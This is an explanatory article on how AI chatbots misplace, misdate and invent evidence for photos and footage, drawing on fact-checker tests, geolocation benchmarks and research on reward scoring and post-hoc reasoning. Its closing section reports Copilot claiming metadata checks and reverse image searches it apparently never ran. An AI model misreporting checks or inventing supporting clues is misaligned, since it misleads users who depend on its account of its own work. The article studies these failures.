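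Full Fact tested chatbots more systematically. From February 2026, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact-check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) before publication and again afterwards. The first round matters because the chatbots couldn't yet copy Full Fact's answer, just as they can't when someone asks about a video on the day it spreads.

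In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Many involved AI-generated pictures or claims without any picture, but about a quarter involved real photos or footage that a chatbot assigned to the wrong place, date or event. The table lists some of them.

| What the photo or video showed | What the chatbot answered | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A gas explosion in Russia | A large fire in Belfast | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok |
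| A fire in Saudi Arabia in 2022 | A fire in Tel Aviv | Grok |
| A traffic jam in Armenia | People trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages | Grok |
| The same traffic jam | The Burning Man festival in Nevada, September 2023 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A Corpus Christi procession in Poland | A protest in Southampton | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The same procession | Polish farmers protesting | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
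| Spanish football fans | A protest in Albania against a land sale | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok |
| A Gujarati community event in Blackburn | A parish council meeting in Handforth, December 2020 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Some of these answers, such as Belfast and Crimea, probably repeat the false claim that Full Fact was checking, in which case the model's answer supported a story that was already circulating. Burning Man and Handforth more likely came from the model itself. The video of the Handforth meeting had gone viral, so Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have replaced an obscure gathering with a famous one, much as other models have done with pubs and buildings.

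Chatbots also got the date alone wrong. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT attributed a video of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march to the march of the same name in May 2026. A description of the crowd and its flags would fit both marches equally well.

Each company's model misidentified the fire near Glasgow Central Station differently. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, ChatGPT gave the invented match with N12's footage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it old footage from October 2024. ChatGPT's answer also included October 2024, so anyone who checked Gemini against ChatGPT would have found the same wrong date in both answers.

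The figure of 39 isn't an error rate. Full Fact counted a false answer about a claim only once, even when several models gave it, and a list of failures doesn't show how many questions the chatbots answered correctly. The claims also came from a fact-checking desk, so they were harder than an average user's questions.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The objection is partly fair, since two of the three models belonged to an older generation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was newer, and it still placed the Russian explosion in Belfast and the Polish procession in Southampton. Google's retest is less convincing, because the company ran it after Full Fact had been in contact, when Full Fact's articles on these claims were already online for Gemini to find.

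In Full Fact's second round, after publication, several chatbots corrected their answers, often citing the organisation's fact-checks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated the September 2025 march to May 2026 and labelled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

### Two pictures from 2026

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photo of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

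Gemini and Grok reportedly gave the picture another false origin, describing it as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI. Rows of new graves look much the same after an earthquake as after an air strike, so a description of the photo couldn't establish which had caused the deaths. Researchers confirmed the location by comparing the photo with satellite images and other pictures of the site. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

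After a White House state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, a fake image spread showing Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) reports that Grok correctly identified the dinner, its date and the East Room but wrongly called the image real. When Novak pressed it, Grok answered that the people, the clothing and the room all fitted the documented event.

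The scene fit the event because someone had altered a genuine photo that Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images at the dinner. Matching the scene to the event could not have exposed the change. That required finding Dietsch's original on Getty's website and comparing the two. ChatGPT and Gemini both rejected the altered version, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused together. Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

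## Why does a model name a place when the image does not settle it?

Copilot replied that there wasn't enough evidence to decide about the dinner photo, and any chatbot could have said the same. That reply would often suit a photo of a small harbour with palm trees, but models tend to name a town instead. Limited skill is one reason, but some of the causes don't go away as models improve.

### Tests that reward guessing

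Students who don't know an answer will guess if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess for the same reason. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 40% certain a photo shows Lisbon earns 0.4 points on average by answering "Lisbon", and even at 5% certainty it would earn 0.05. Kalai and colleagues show that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs.

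A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess at 40% certainty earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. The break-even point is 75% certainty. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a certainty of t. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up information. Bellingcat's 2025 geolocation test also gave no credit for "I don't know".

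OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images. The last two rows of the table apply the two scoring rules to the article's figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
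| Points per 100 questions, 3 off for each error | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than the newer model when answers are marked only right or wrong, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The two models had about the same knowledge, so skill can't explain the difference in guessing.

Newer models haven't steadily become more cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* shows the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declining to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model detect when it lacks an answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, hardly ever declined.

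Current models show the same gap between knowledge and caution. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a test of factual questions that penalises errors but not refusals. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%), presumably because it declined most questions.

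These questions were all text, but Zhang and Wang found a similar gap with photos. Given a photo and a rough hint, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash came within a kilometre of the true location about equally often (52.6% and 51.2%). When asked whether a photo came from a particular place, Gemini wrongly agreed 35.1% of the time and Opus 5 13.1%. Opus 5 also rejected more than half of the true claims, so its lower rate of wrong agreement reflects a stricter standard rather than a better ability to recognise places.

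Besides arguing that scoring keeps models guessing, Kalai and colleagues explain where the wrong answers come from. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A press photographer's name is as arbitrary as a birthday, whereas locations do follow patterns, so a more capable model should improve more at naming places than at naming photographers.

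A web search can supply the missing name, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

### What geolocation training rewards

The reward formulas used to train geolocation models can also favour guessing. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, trained a model called Geo-R by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for each photo, a formula scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

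The formula multiplies a distance score by a format score. The format score is 1 if the answer contains exactly one valid pair of coordinates in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The distance score depends on the error d, in kilometres:

- Up to 750 km: 1 − 0.5 × d/750
- From 750 to 2,500 km: 0.5 − 0.3 × (d − 750)/1,750
- Beyond 2,500 km: 0.2 − 0.2 × (d − 2,500)/17,500

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
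| The exact spot | 1 |
| 100 km off | 0.93 |
| 1,000 km off | 0.46 |
| 10,000 km off | 0.11 |
| Two candidate locations, one of them exactly right | 0 |
| "The photo doesn't show enough to tell" | 0 |

An answer that misses by a quarter of the Earth's circumference therefore gets a higher reward than an honest refusal. If four answers to the same photo get rewards of 0.93, 0.46, 0.11 and 0, the average is about 0.38. The wild guess (0.11) and the refusal (0) are both below average, so training discourages both, but it discourages the refusal more.

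The format rule is practical because a program can't measure the error of an answer without coordinates. But Wu and colleagues class an answer with several candidates as a "format hallucination", even though a shortlist may be the most accurate answer to an ambiguous photo. They also trained Geo-R on 200,000 photos taken far from cities and famous sights, many of them visually ambiguous. Abstaining would often be reasonable for such photos, but the formula doesn't reward it.

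Other groups reward matching place names instead of short distances. In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give their model, GLOBE, no reward for the wrong country, part of the reward for the right country alone, and all of it for the right country and city. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, with a reward of 0.2 out of 1 for the country alone. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 points for the right city, 2 for the right state or province, and 1 for the right country.

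Under these rules, a model that can identify the country can also guess a city without risking a lower reward. Suppose the country is certain to be right but the city has only a 10% chance of being right. Under the GeoVista rule, naming only the country earns 1 point. Adding the city earns 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 points on average, even if every wrong city is also in the wrong state. HoloGeo also has a reward for good reasoning, which favours specific country and city names over vague answers.

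Researchers also tend to remove the photos from which a model could learn to abstain. Li and colleagues filtered out images that other models had judged impossible to locate. Their reward includes a score for how locatable a photo is, but as they write the formula, this score depends only on the photo. Every answer to that photo therefore gets the same amount, which cancels out when training compares the answers. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score to determine how long the model reasons, not whether it answers.

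Even a penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if the model has no way to decline. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give their model 1 point for a right choice and subtract 1 for a wrong one. But the model must match a street-level panorama to the one correct satellite image among several, so its best strategy is still to pick the most likely image.

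These formulas show what training favours, but they don't measure how much guessing it causes. They come from research models, and ChatGPT or Gemini may be trained with different rewards. Commercial chatbots learn partly from ratings of whole answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if those ratings favour long and confident answers, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications.

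### Three possible cities, one address

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a building in the Spanish colonial style, which could be in Mexico City, Lima or Madrid. Suppose a model gives these cities probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it has to name one location, its best choice is Mexico City, which will be wrong half the time. The answer looks the same as it would if the model were certain.

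Geo-R's formula would give "Mexico City" an average reward of about 0.58, because even wrong guesses get partial credit, and would give the list of three nothing. The model also writes the city before the street, so any street it then names has to be in Mexico City. Each further detail makes the answer look better supported, although the city had only slightly better than even odds of being right.

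The doubt may reappear if someone repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The three different dates show that the model was guessing, though any one of them alone would have looked like a fact it had stored.

Zhang and Cheng's test required coordinates, a city and a country for every photo. Requirements like this account for some of the guessing that researchers observe. In Zhang and Wang's test, 43.6% of answers declined to name a building when that was offered as an option, but only 1.6% did when it wasn't.

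The form can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok wasn't filling one in when X users asked it about the photos from Gaza. A chatbot writing ordinary sentences can list three cities, so if it still names only one, something other than a form is the cause.

A better model will recognise more buildings, so it will less often have to choose between several possible places. But it still can't locate a photo that fits more than one place, such as one of a corridor in a chain hotel. If it has to give one address anyway, its guesses will look exactly like its correct answers, and users will have more reason to trust them.

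### Does one clue decide the answer?

Zhang and Cheng asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate 300 street panoramas from the world's largest cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models that saw all 300, placing 49% within 1 km and 81.7% within 25 km. Its mean error was still 141 km, so the other 18.3% of its guesses must have been off by roughly 660 to 770 km on average.

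Zhang and Cheng hypothesise that a model looks for "decisive evidence", a single strong clue such as the name of a station, rather than narrowing the location down step by step. If it finds one and interprets it correctly, the answer is very accurate. Without one, it makes a best guess from generic features and may be far off.

To find out which clues are decisive, researchers had a second language model sort the clues in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into 16 types. Building style came up in 97% of cases. Answers that cited stations, bus stops or airports had the smallest average error, followed by those that cited text. Answers that cited vehicles had large errors, probably because Google blurs number plates in Street View.

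This is a hypothesis, and the results fit other explanations too. Photos with a station probably also contain more signs and better-known streets, so the station itself may not have affected the answer. The list also shows only the clues the model wrote down, which may not be the ones that determined its answer. A third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were between 1 and 25 km off, so the results don't divide neatly into accurate answers and very distant ones.

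Even a careful reasoner would sometimes make huge errors. Zhang and Cheng themselves note that Spanish colonial architecture may suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to suggest a random point 200 km outside Mexico City. Someone choosing between those cities will be either right or thousands of kilometres off, however many clues they weigh.

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly how much a single clue affects a model's answer, by hiding the clue. For example, a model may answer "Paris" for a photo of Las Vegas because Las Vegas has a copy of the Eiffel Tower. For each photo, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the whole picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. The landmark alone determines the tempting answer, which is Paris in this example.

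Suppose a model gives Paris 80% and Las Vegas 10% when it sees the whole picture, but 10% and 40% when the tower is masked. The first of the two measures, bias intensity, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the landmark raises the probability of the tempting answer, Paris. That factor is 8, so the intensity is log 8, or about 2.1. The second, bias harmfulness, is the logarithm of the factor by which the landmark shifts the odds against the true answer, Las Vegas. Las Vegas is four times as likely as Paris with the tower masked but only an eighth as likely with it visible, so the factor is 32 and the harmfulness is log 32, or about 3.5.

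Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 photos that scored high on both measures for one large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Among the general-purpose models they tried, GPT-4o placed 30.5% of these photos within 25 km of their true location, GPT-4o mini 19.5% and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B 16.8%. More capable models seem to handle misleading landmarks better, though GPT-4o still misplaced most of the photos. The set can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the photos for their misleading landmarks.

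### Famous places and expected sights

Models are much more accurate about famous buildings than ordinary ones. In *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed models photos of buildings from Wikipedia and asked when each was built, using page views as a measure of fame. Gemini 2.0 Flash was within five years of the correct date for 58% of the buildings with more than 100,000 views in a year, but for only 24% of those with fewer than 100.

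Gemini probably did better on famous buildings because it had memorized their dates from text in its training data. Conventional image models did slightly worse on famous buildings than on obscure ones, which suggests that the famous ones aren't simply easier to date. The models were tested on dating buildings rather than geolocation, and they are now old.

Models know famous places better, but the evidence that they wrongly name a famous place instead of an obscure one is still mostly anecdotal, as with the traveller's building and the Stags Head pub. Zhang and Wang's tests measure how a place mentioned by the user affects the model's answer, not how often a model substitutes a landmark on its own.

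The training data may explain such substitutions. If most training photos of a certain kind of façade show one famous building, naming that building is a reasonable guess for a random photo from the web. It is a worse guess for users' photos, because people usually ask about buildings they don't recognise. A stronger model may avoid the mistake by detecting a detail that rules out the famous place, as Mythos 5 may have done with the pub.

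Models can miss details that are in plain sight. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and models failed to detect the change. The models averaged 17% accuracy on counting tasks of this kind. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar surroundings contributed to the errors. A model that reports three stripes because the logo usually has three may also report a certain type of sign in a photo of Germany because such signs are usual there.

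The expectation doesn't seem to come from the wording of the question. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how models count the parts of familiar things, replaced specific names in its questions with general ones, such as "this animal" for "this parrot". The models still made the same biased errors on altered pictures.

In the study by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, and then fell again.

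Software may also shrink a photo until the model can't read a small clue in it. Wang and colleagues let GeoVista enlarge parts of an image, and they limited their benchmark to images of at least a million pixels so that clues would stay legible. These choices suggest that lost detail matters, but they don't show how many wrong locations it causes. Better models are more likely to remove this cause than the others, since newer ones already accept larger images, but they still can't read a sign that the camera recorded as a blur.

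## Are the clues a model cites really in the photo?

A model may correctly place a photo in Germany but report a road sign that isn't in the photo, because such signs are common there. Judging the clues requires knowing which details in a photo reveal its location, and few people know this better than the best GeoGuessr players. Talreja and colleagues built their benchmark, GeoRC, from the reasons that three such players wrote down, and presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

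The three players co-wrote the paper. Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam rank in the game's top 0.01%, and Radu Casapu won the world championship in 2025. Each of them wrote a reasoning chain for the same 150 Street View scenes, and they divided another 350 among themselves, which makes 800 chains for 500 scenes.

Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Casapu worked out that a country road was in Galicia, in north-western Spain, by combining three clues, none of which would be enough alone. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal.

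The instructions to the players encouraged this kind of reasoning. A good entry describes a visible feature and lists the places where it occurs, such as a short roadside post with a black cap, found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. "This is an Austrian bollard" is a worse entry because the reader has to take it on trust. The players cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, most often, followed by vegetation and architecture.

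### How the scoring works

The researchers asked nine VLMs to locate the same scenes and list their evidence. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then acted as judge. It compared each point on one list with the whole of the other list and gave it a score from 0 (no match) to 100 (the same point in other words). This produces three figures:

- Precision is the average score of the model's points. It is low if the model cites many things that the expert did not.
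- Recall is the average score of the expert's points. It is low if the model misses much of what the expert saw.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is always closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose an expert places a photo in Brazil because of double yellow centre lines, square concrete poles, white kerbs and a road sign with a black back. A model cites the yellow lines, "concrete poles" and tropical plants. The judge might score the model's three clues 100, 50 and 0, so precision is 50. The expert's four clues might score 100, 50, 0 and 0, so recall is 37.5. F1 is then about 43.

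The judge never sees the photo. If the tropical plants in this example were invented, the model would score the same as if they were real and the expert hadn't mentioned them. The human graders whose marks served as the standard were also told to ignore whether a feature was tied to the right region, so white outer lines "typical of Africa" and white outer lines "typical of the Middle East" counted as agreement. An F1 of 43 therefore measures how closely the model's evidence resembles an expert's, and doesn't mean that 57% of the clues are false.

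The researchers tried a judge that looked at the photo, hoping it would catch invented clues. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of human graders, compared with 0.69 for the judge they chose, which read only the lists. Even 0.69 is moderate, and the chosen judge's score for a single chain was typically about 12 points away from the human score. But its scores were too high about as much as they were too low, so an average over 800 chains is much more reliable than any single score. The human graders' agreement with each other on F1 was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

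### Experts, models and a model that never saw the photo

The table gives GeoRC's results, rounded to whole numbers. The last row is a baseline from the language model that listed clues using the name of the place but not the photo.

| Who wrote the reasons | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55 | 65 | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 48 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 44 | 43 | 91% |
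| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 44 | 43 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 38 | 40 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24 | 48 | 29 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 36 | 25 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22 | 37 | 24 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 25 | 22 | 64% |
| Language model without the photo | 28 | 20 | 18 | told in advance |

(F1 seems to be an average over individual chains, so it doesn't follow exactly from the two columns before it.)

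The experts score 57 out of 100 against each other because their lists of clues aren't exhaustive. One player may correctly recognise Brazil by its poles and another by its road markings. A fair target for a model is therefore 57, while a model that learned nothing from the photo except the place should get about 18. The best commercial models are roughly two thirds of the way from 18 to 57.

Most of the remaining gap is in recall. Gemini 3 Pro's points matched an expert's list almost as well as another expert's points did (52 against 55), but they covered much less of what the experts had noticed (38 against 65). Many of the clues that the experts saw and the models didn't mention are small, such as yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama and snow poles far down a road in Norway. This is consistent with detail getting lost before a model can use it.

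The small open models did far worse. Their precision (22 to 27) was lower than the language model's (28), even though it never saw the photo. They beat it on F1 only because their lists covered more of the experts' points. The researchers attributed Qwen2.5-VL's wider coverage to long lists of features that don't help identify a place. The comparison is a little unfair, since the baseline always had the correct country, while these models got it wrong for at least three photos in ten. Still, a reader would have learned little from their lists about what was in the photo.

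GeoRC has other weaknesses as a comparison of people and models. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. Every model got the same prompt, though some might have done better with another. The researchers also lacked the computing power to run the largest open models. The newest model in the table, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, and Google and OpenAI have released stronger ones since.

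Later scores on the benchmark may not be comparable with the original ones. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports an F1 of 60 for its own system, which would put it above the human experts. But the same table gives 49 to GeoCLIP, which matches photos to coordinates and writes no reasons. That is more than GPT-5 got in the original test, so the two tables can't be on the same scale.

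### Why a right answer does not vouch for its reasons

Among the five commercial models, there is no sign that those with better reasons, as measured by F1, identify the country more often. If anything, they do so less often. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 but the lowest accuracy, and failed to identify the country for more than a fifth of the photos. Gemini 3 Pro got the country right for 90% of the photos but had the lowest F1. The differences in F1 are small, however.

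In the most extreme case, the researchers gave a language model the correct country every time but not the photo. Its reasons were the worst in the table, apart from a control that used reasoning chains from other places.

For IMAGEO-Bench, Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a photo of a narrow street with a café, and it correctly answered Paris. As evidence, it wrote that the street's layout matched Rue Cler, a market street in the 7th arrondissement. The coordinates recorded for the photo are about 3.5 km from there. A test of city accuracy marks the answer as right, even though a photo of another street can't show the layout of Rue Cler. The model also cited the French word on the awning, which was much better evidence.

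The problem also occurs outside geolocation. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split models' reasoning into perception steps, which describe the picture, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from the description. Only perception steps can be checked against the image. They found that models sometimes reached correct answers from false descriptions and wrong answers from accurate ones. A model's rate of correct answers was a poor guide to how often it described the image correctly.

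Some tests now check a model's clues as well as its answer. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a benchmark that includes identifying locations, has a strict version meant to exclude lucky guesses, in which an answer counts only if the clues in the model's reasoning overlap with the true clue. Qian and colleagues score the reasoning in EarthWhere against human-verified clues, weighting each clue by how much it adds to the others. A legible town name would then count for more than a row of palm trees. Neither method can show whether the model used the clue it mentioned.

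### Clues that mislead, clues that are missing and clues that say nothing

Talreja and colleagues read the low-scoring chains and found several kinds of error besides false claims of using tools. They give examples of each but no counts, so the paper doesn't show which is most common.

The first error is to treat a feature found in several countries as proof of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the post beside the Czech road its "most definitive piece of evidence" for Germany. GPT-5 placed an Indonesian scene in the Philippines because of banana and cassava plants, simple overhead wiring and a small satellite dish. Such features may well be common in the Philippines, but that doesn't rule out Indonesia. When the human experts had the same sort of clue, they considered several countries and used later clues to decide between them.

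This kind of error is hard for a non-expert to catch, because checking the Czech photo will confirm that the post is there. The non-expert would also need to know where else such posts are found.

Other clues are not in the photo at all, or not in the form that the model describes. In a photo of farmland in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a large industrial complex in the distance and identified it as a particular sugar company's plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. It also placed the camera west of the Nile, facing east towards the city. A factory may have been visible, but nothing in the image supported the name, the river or the direction. The invented road signs also belong in this group.

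A third group of clues is true but doesn't support the answer. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds, which it described as consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia, and a well-maintained road. The photo was from Australia, but both clues would fit a large part of the world. A reader who checks them will find them correct, and may then trust the rest of the list more than it deserves.

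A small experiment with Gemma 3 suggests how easily a model can cite the same weak clue for two different places. The researchers gave the model the same photo at full size and shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. At full size, it answered North Dakota and cited power lines on poles as a common feature of rural North America. With the small copy, it answered Kharkiv in Ukraine and again cited overhead power lines on wooden poles.

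### Did the model choose the place first?

Talreja and colleagues think that models often recognise the place first and find reasons for it afterwards. They write that weak reasoning chains start with a conclusion and use the later steps to justify it. James Hays, a co-author who has worked on geolocation for almost 20 years, asks why an invented feature so often agrees with a correct guess. He told Georgia Tech that the models are "implicitly recognizing that it was Italy for many reasons" and then looking for support.

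That argument is good when the answer is right. A sign that doesn't exist can't have led the model to the correct country, except by luck, so something else must have. When the answer is wrong, it is much harder to tell whether the false clue came before or after the choice of country. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have chosen Egypt and then described a distant factory as an Egyptian one, or it may have mistaken the factory for a specific Egyptian one and chosen Egypt for that reason, and its text would look the same either way.

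The order of the sentences is also weak evidence. GeoRC's prompt told each model to guess the country and city and then identify the evidence behind the guess, so a model that names the place first is following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't name the place first in its answer about the Czech road, which presents the post and then concludes "Germany" at the end, but its reasoning was no better.

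Researchers can test more directly whether a model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning by looking at its internal activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small text-only models answering yes-or-no questions. They recorded each model's activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from them. When the questions asked whether a statement contains an anachronism, the classifier ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least about 99% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance. For logic puzzles, the rate was 69% to 88%, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

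The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer. The models often switched, and some invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is a clear case of after-the-fact justification, because the models were giving reasons for an answer the researchers had chosen. Recognising Italy in a photo is probably more like spotting an anachronism than solving a logic puzzle, but the study used no photos, and its largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

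The written reasoning in that study did affect the models' answers, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with a flawed version that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions.

### What happens when the clue changes

Altering the photo is another way to test whether a clue matters. Li and colleagues hid visible text, such as signs, shop names and number plates, and asked two models again. On street scenes from around the world, Gemini 2.5 Pro's city accuracy fell from 48.8% to 21.0%, and its median error grew from under 3 km to 111 km. For o3, city accuracy fell from 46.6% to 24.0%. So a model that cites a street sign may well have used that sort of evidence. On photos of American shops, hotels and similar places, hiding the text lowered both models' accuracy by only 6 to 7 percentage points, perhaps because the name of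 a restaurant chain doesn't indicate a city.

In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered single clues in photos while developing a way to protect people's privacy by editing photos before they go online. Their results also bear on whether a model's clues or its answer come first. In one example, a model placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and cited the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts as its main evidence. When the researchers removed the Tiffany façade, the model still answered Columbus and gave more weight to other parts of the scene. When they instead added a plaque with the name of José Martí, the Cuban writer, the model moved both its answer and its explanation to Coral Gables, Florida.

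The unchanged answer fits Hays's account, in which the model has already recognised the place and cites new clues when the old ones are removed. It also fits ordinary reasoning from clues, since removing one of six clues that point to Columbus leaves five, and a careful human would give the same answer. The plaque is more informative because the researchers made it up. The model can't have cited it to support a place it had already recognised, so in that case the clue came before the answer.

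The averages show the same pattern. In tests on 172 photos like those people post on social media, o3 named the right city 28.6% of the time. Removing the highest-ranked clue reduced this to 22.1%, and adding a misleading one reduced it to 13.2%. Choosing the most effective of three edits reduced accuracy to 9.4% for the highest-ranked clue and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. This is weak evidence that o3 can identify the clues it depends on, because although o3 supplied the ranking, the formula gives 80% of the weight to how small the clue is in the photo and only 20% to o3's assessment of its importance.

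These results suggest that text and other striking clues often lead a model to its answer. They don't show that less distinctive clues in the same list, such as the style of a house or the state of a road, affected the answer, and readers can't tell from the list which clues did.

An experiment in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on whether asking a model for its clues before its answer makes them more reliable. The researchers removed one object, such as a backpack, from each picture and measured how much this shifted the probabilities of eight open models' answers. They then checked whether the models were more likely to mention the object when removing it had shifted the answer probabilities more. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relation. On one dataset, the correlation averaged 0.30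 for explanations written after the answer and 0.20 for reasoning written before it; on the other, the averages were 0.26 and 0.13. All these correlations are weak, and none of the tasks was geolocation. But explanations written after the answer had the higher correlation for every model, so a model that answers first isn't necessarily giving worse reasons.

### A landmark in nearly every street

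IMAGEO-Bench required each model to fill in fields for landmarks, visible text, cultural indicators and scene layout before giving a location. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, reported a landmark in 99.67% of the images, compared with 41.77% for the other models.

If the figure refers to the benchmark's 6,152 street scenes, Haiku reported a landmark in all but about 20 of them. Most of these scenes show ordinary roads, and for several photos like these, o3 wrote in the landmark field that no iconic landmark was visible. Nearly all the other models were more likely to name the right city when they reported a landmark. Haiku was about as likely or slightly less likely to do so, which is expected when a model reports a landmark in almost every photo.

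Li and colleagues conclude that Haiku often mistook ordinary structures for distinctive ones, which is different from inventing them. A water tower that a model labels a landmark may be in the photo even if the claim that it helps identify the place is false. The audit counted what the models reported and didn't compare it with a human list of landmarks, so it can't separate exaggeration from invention, and 41.77% isn't the true share of photos with a landmark.

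The form may have contributed. It came with a completed example in which the landmark was the Empire State Building and every field contained a confident observation. This could easily lead a weak model to enter something in every field for every photo. GeoRC's prompt has a milder version of the same problem because it suggests looking for lane markings, soil, bollards and visible language. Users who ask a chatbot which road signs gave the location away also imply that the photo contained road signs.

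## Do models claim checks they never made?

Readers can check a model's claim about a road sign by looking at the photo, but the photo can't show them whether the model ran a search. When the Tow Center gave Microsoft's Copilot a screenshot of a press photo from the Myanmar earthquake, Copilot answered with a complete provenance report. According to CJR, it claimed to have extracted the file's metadata, run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder Tool, and searched the public records of the US Copyright Office. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

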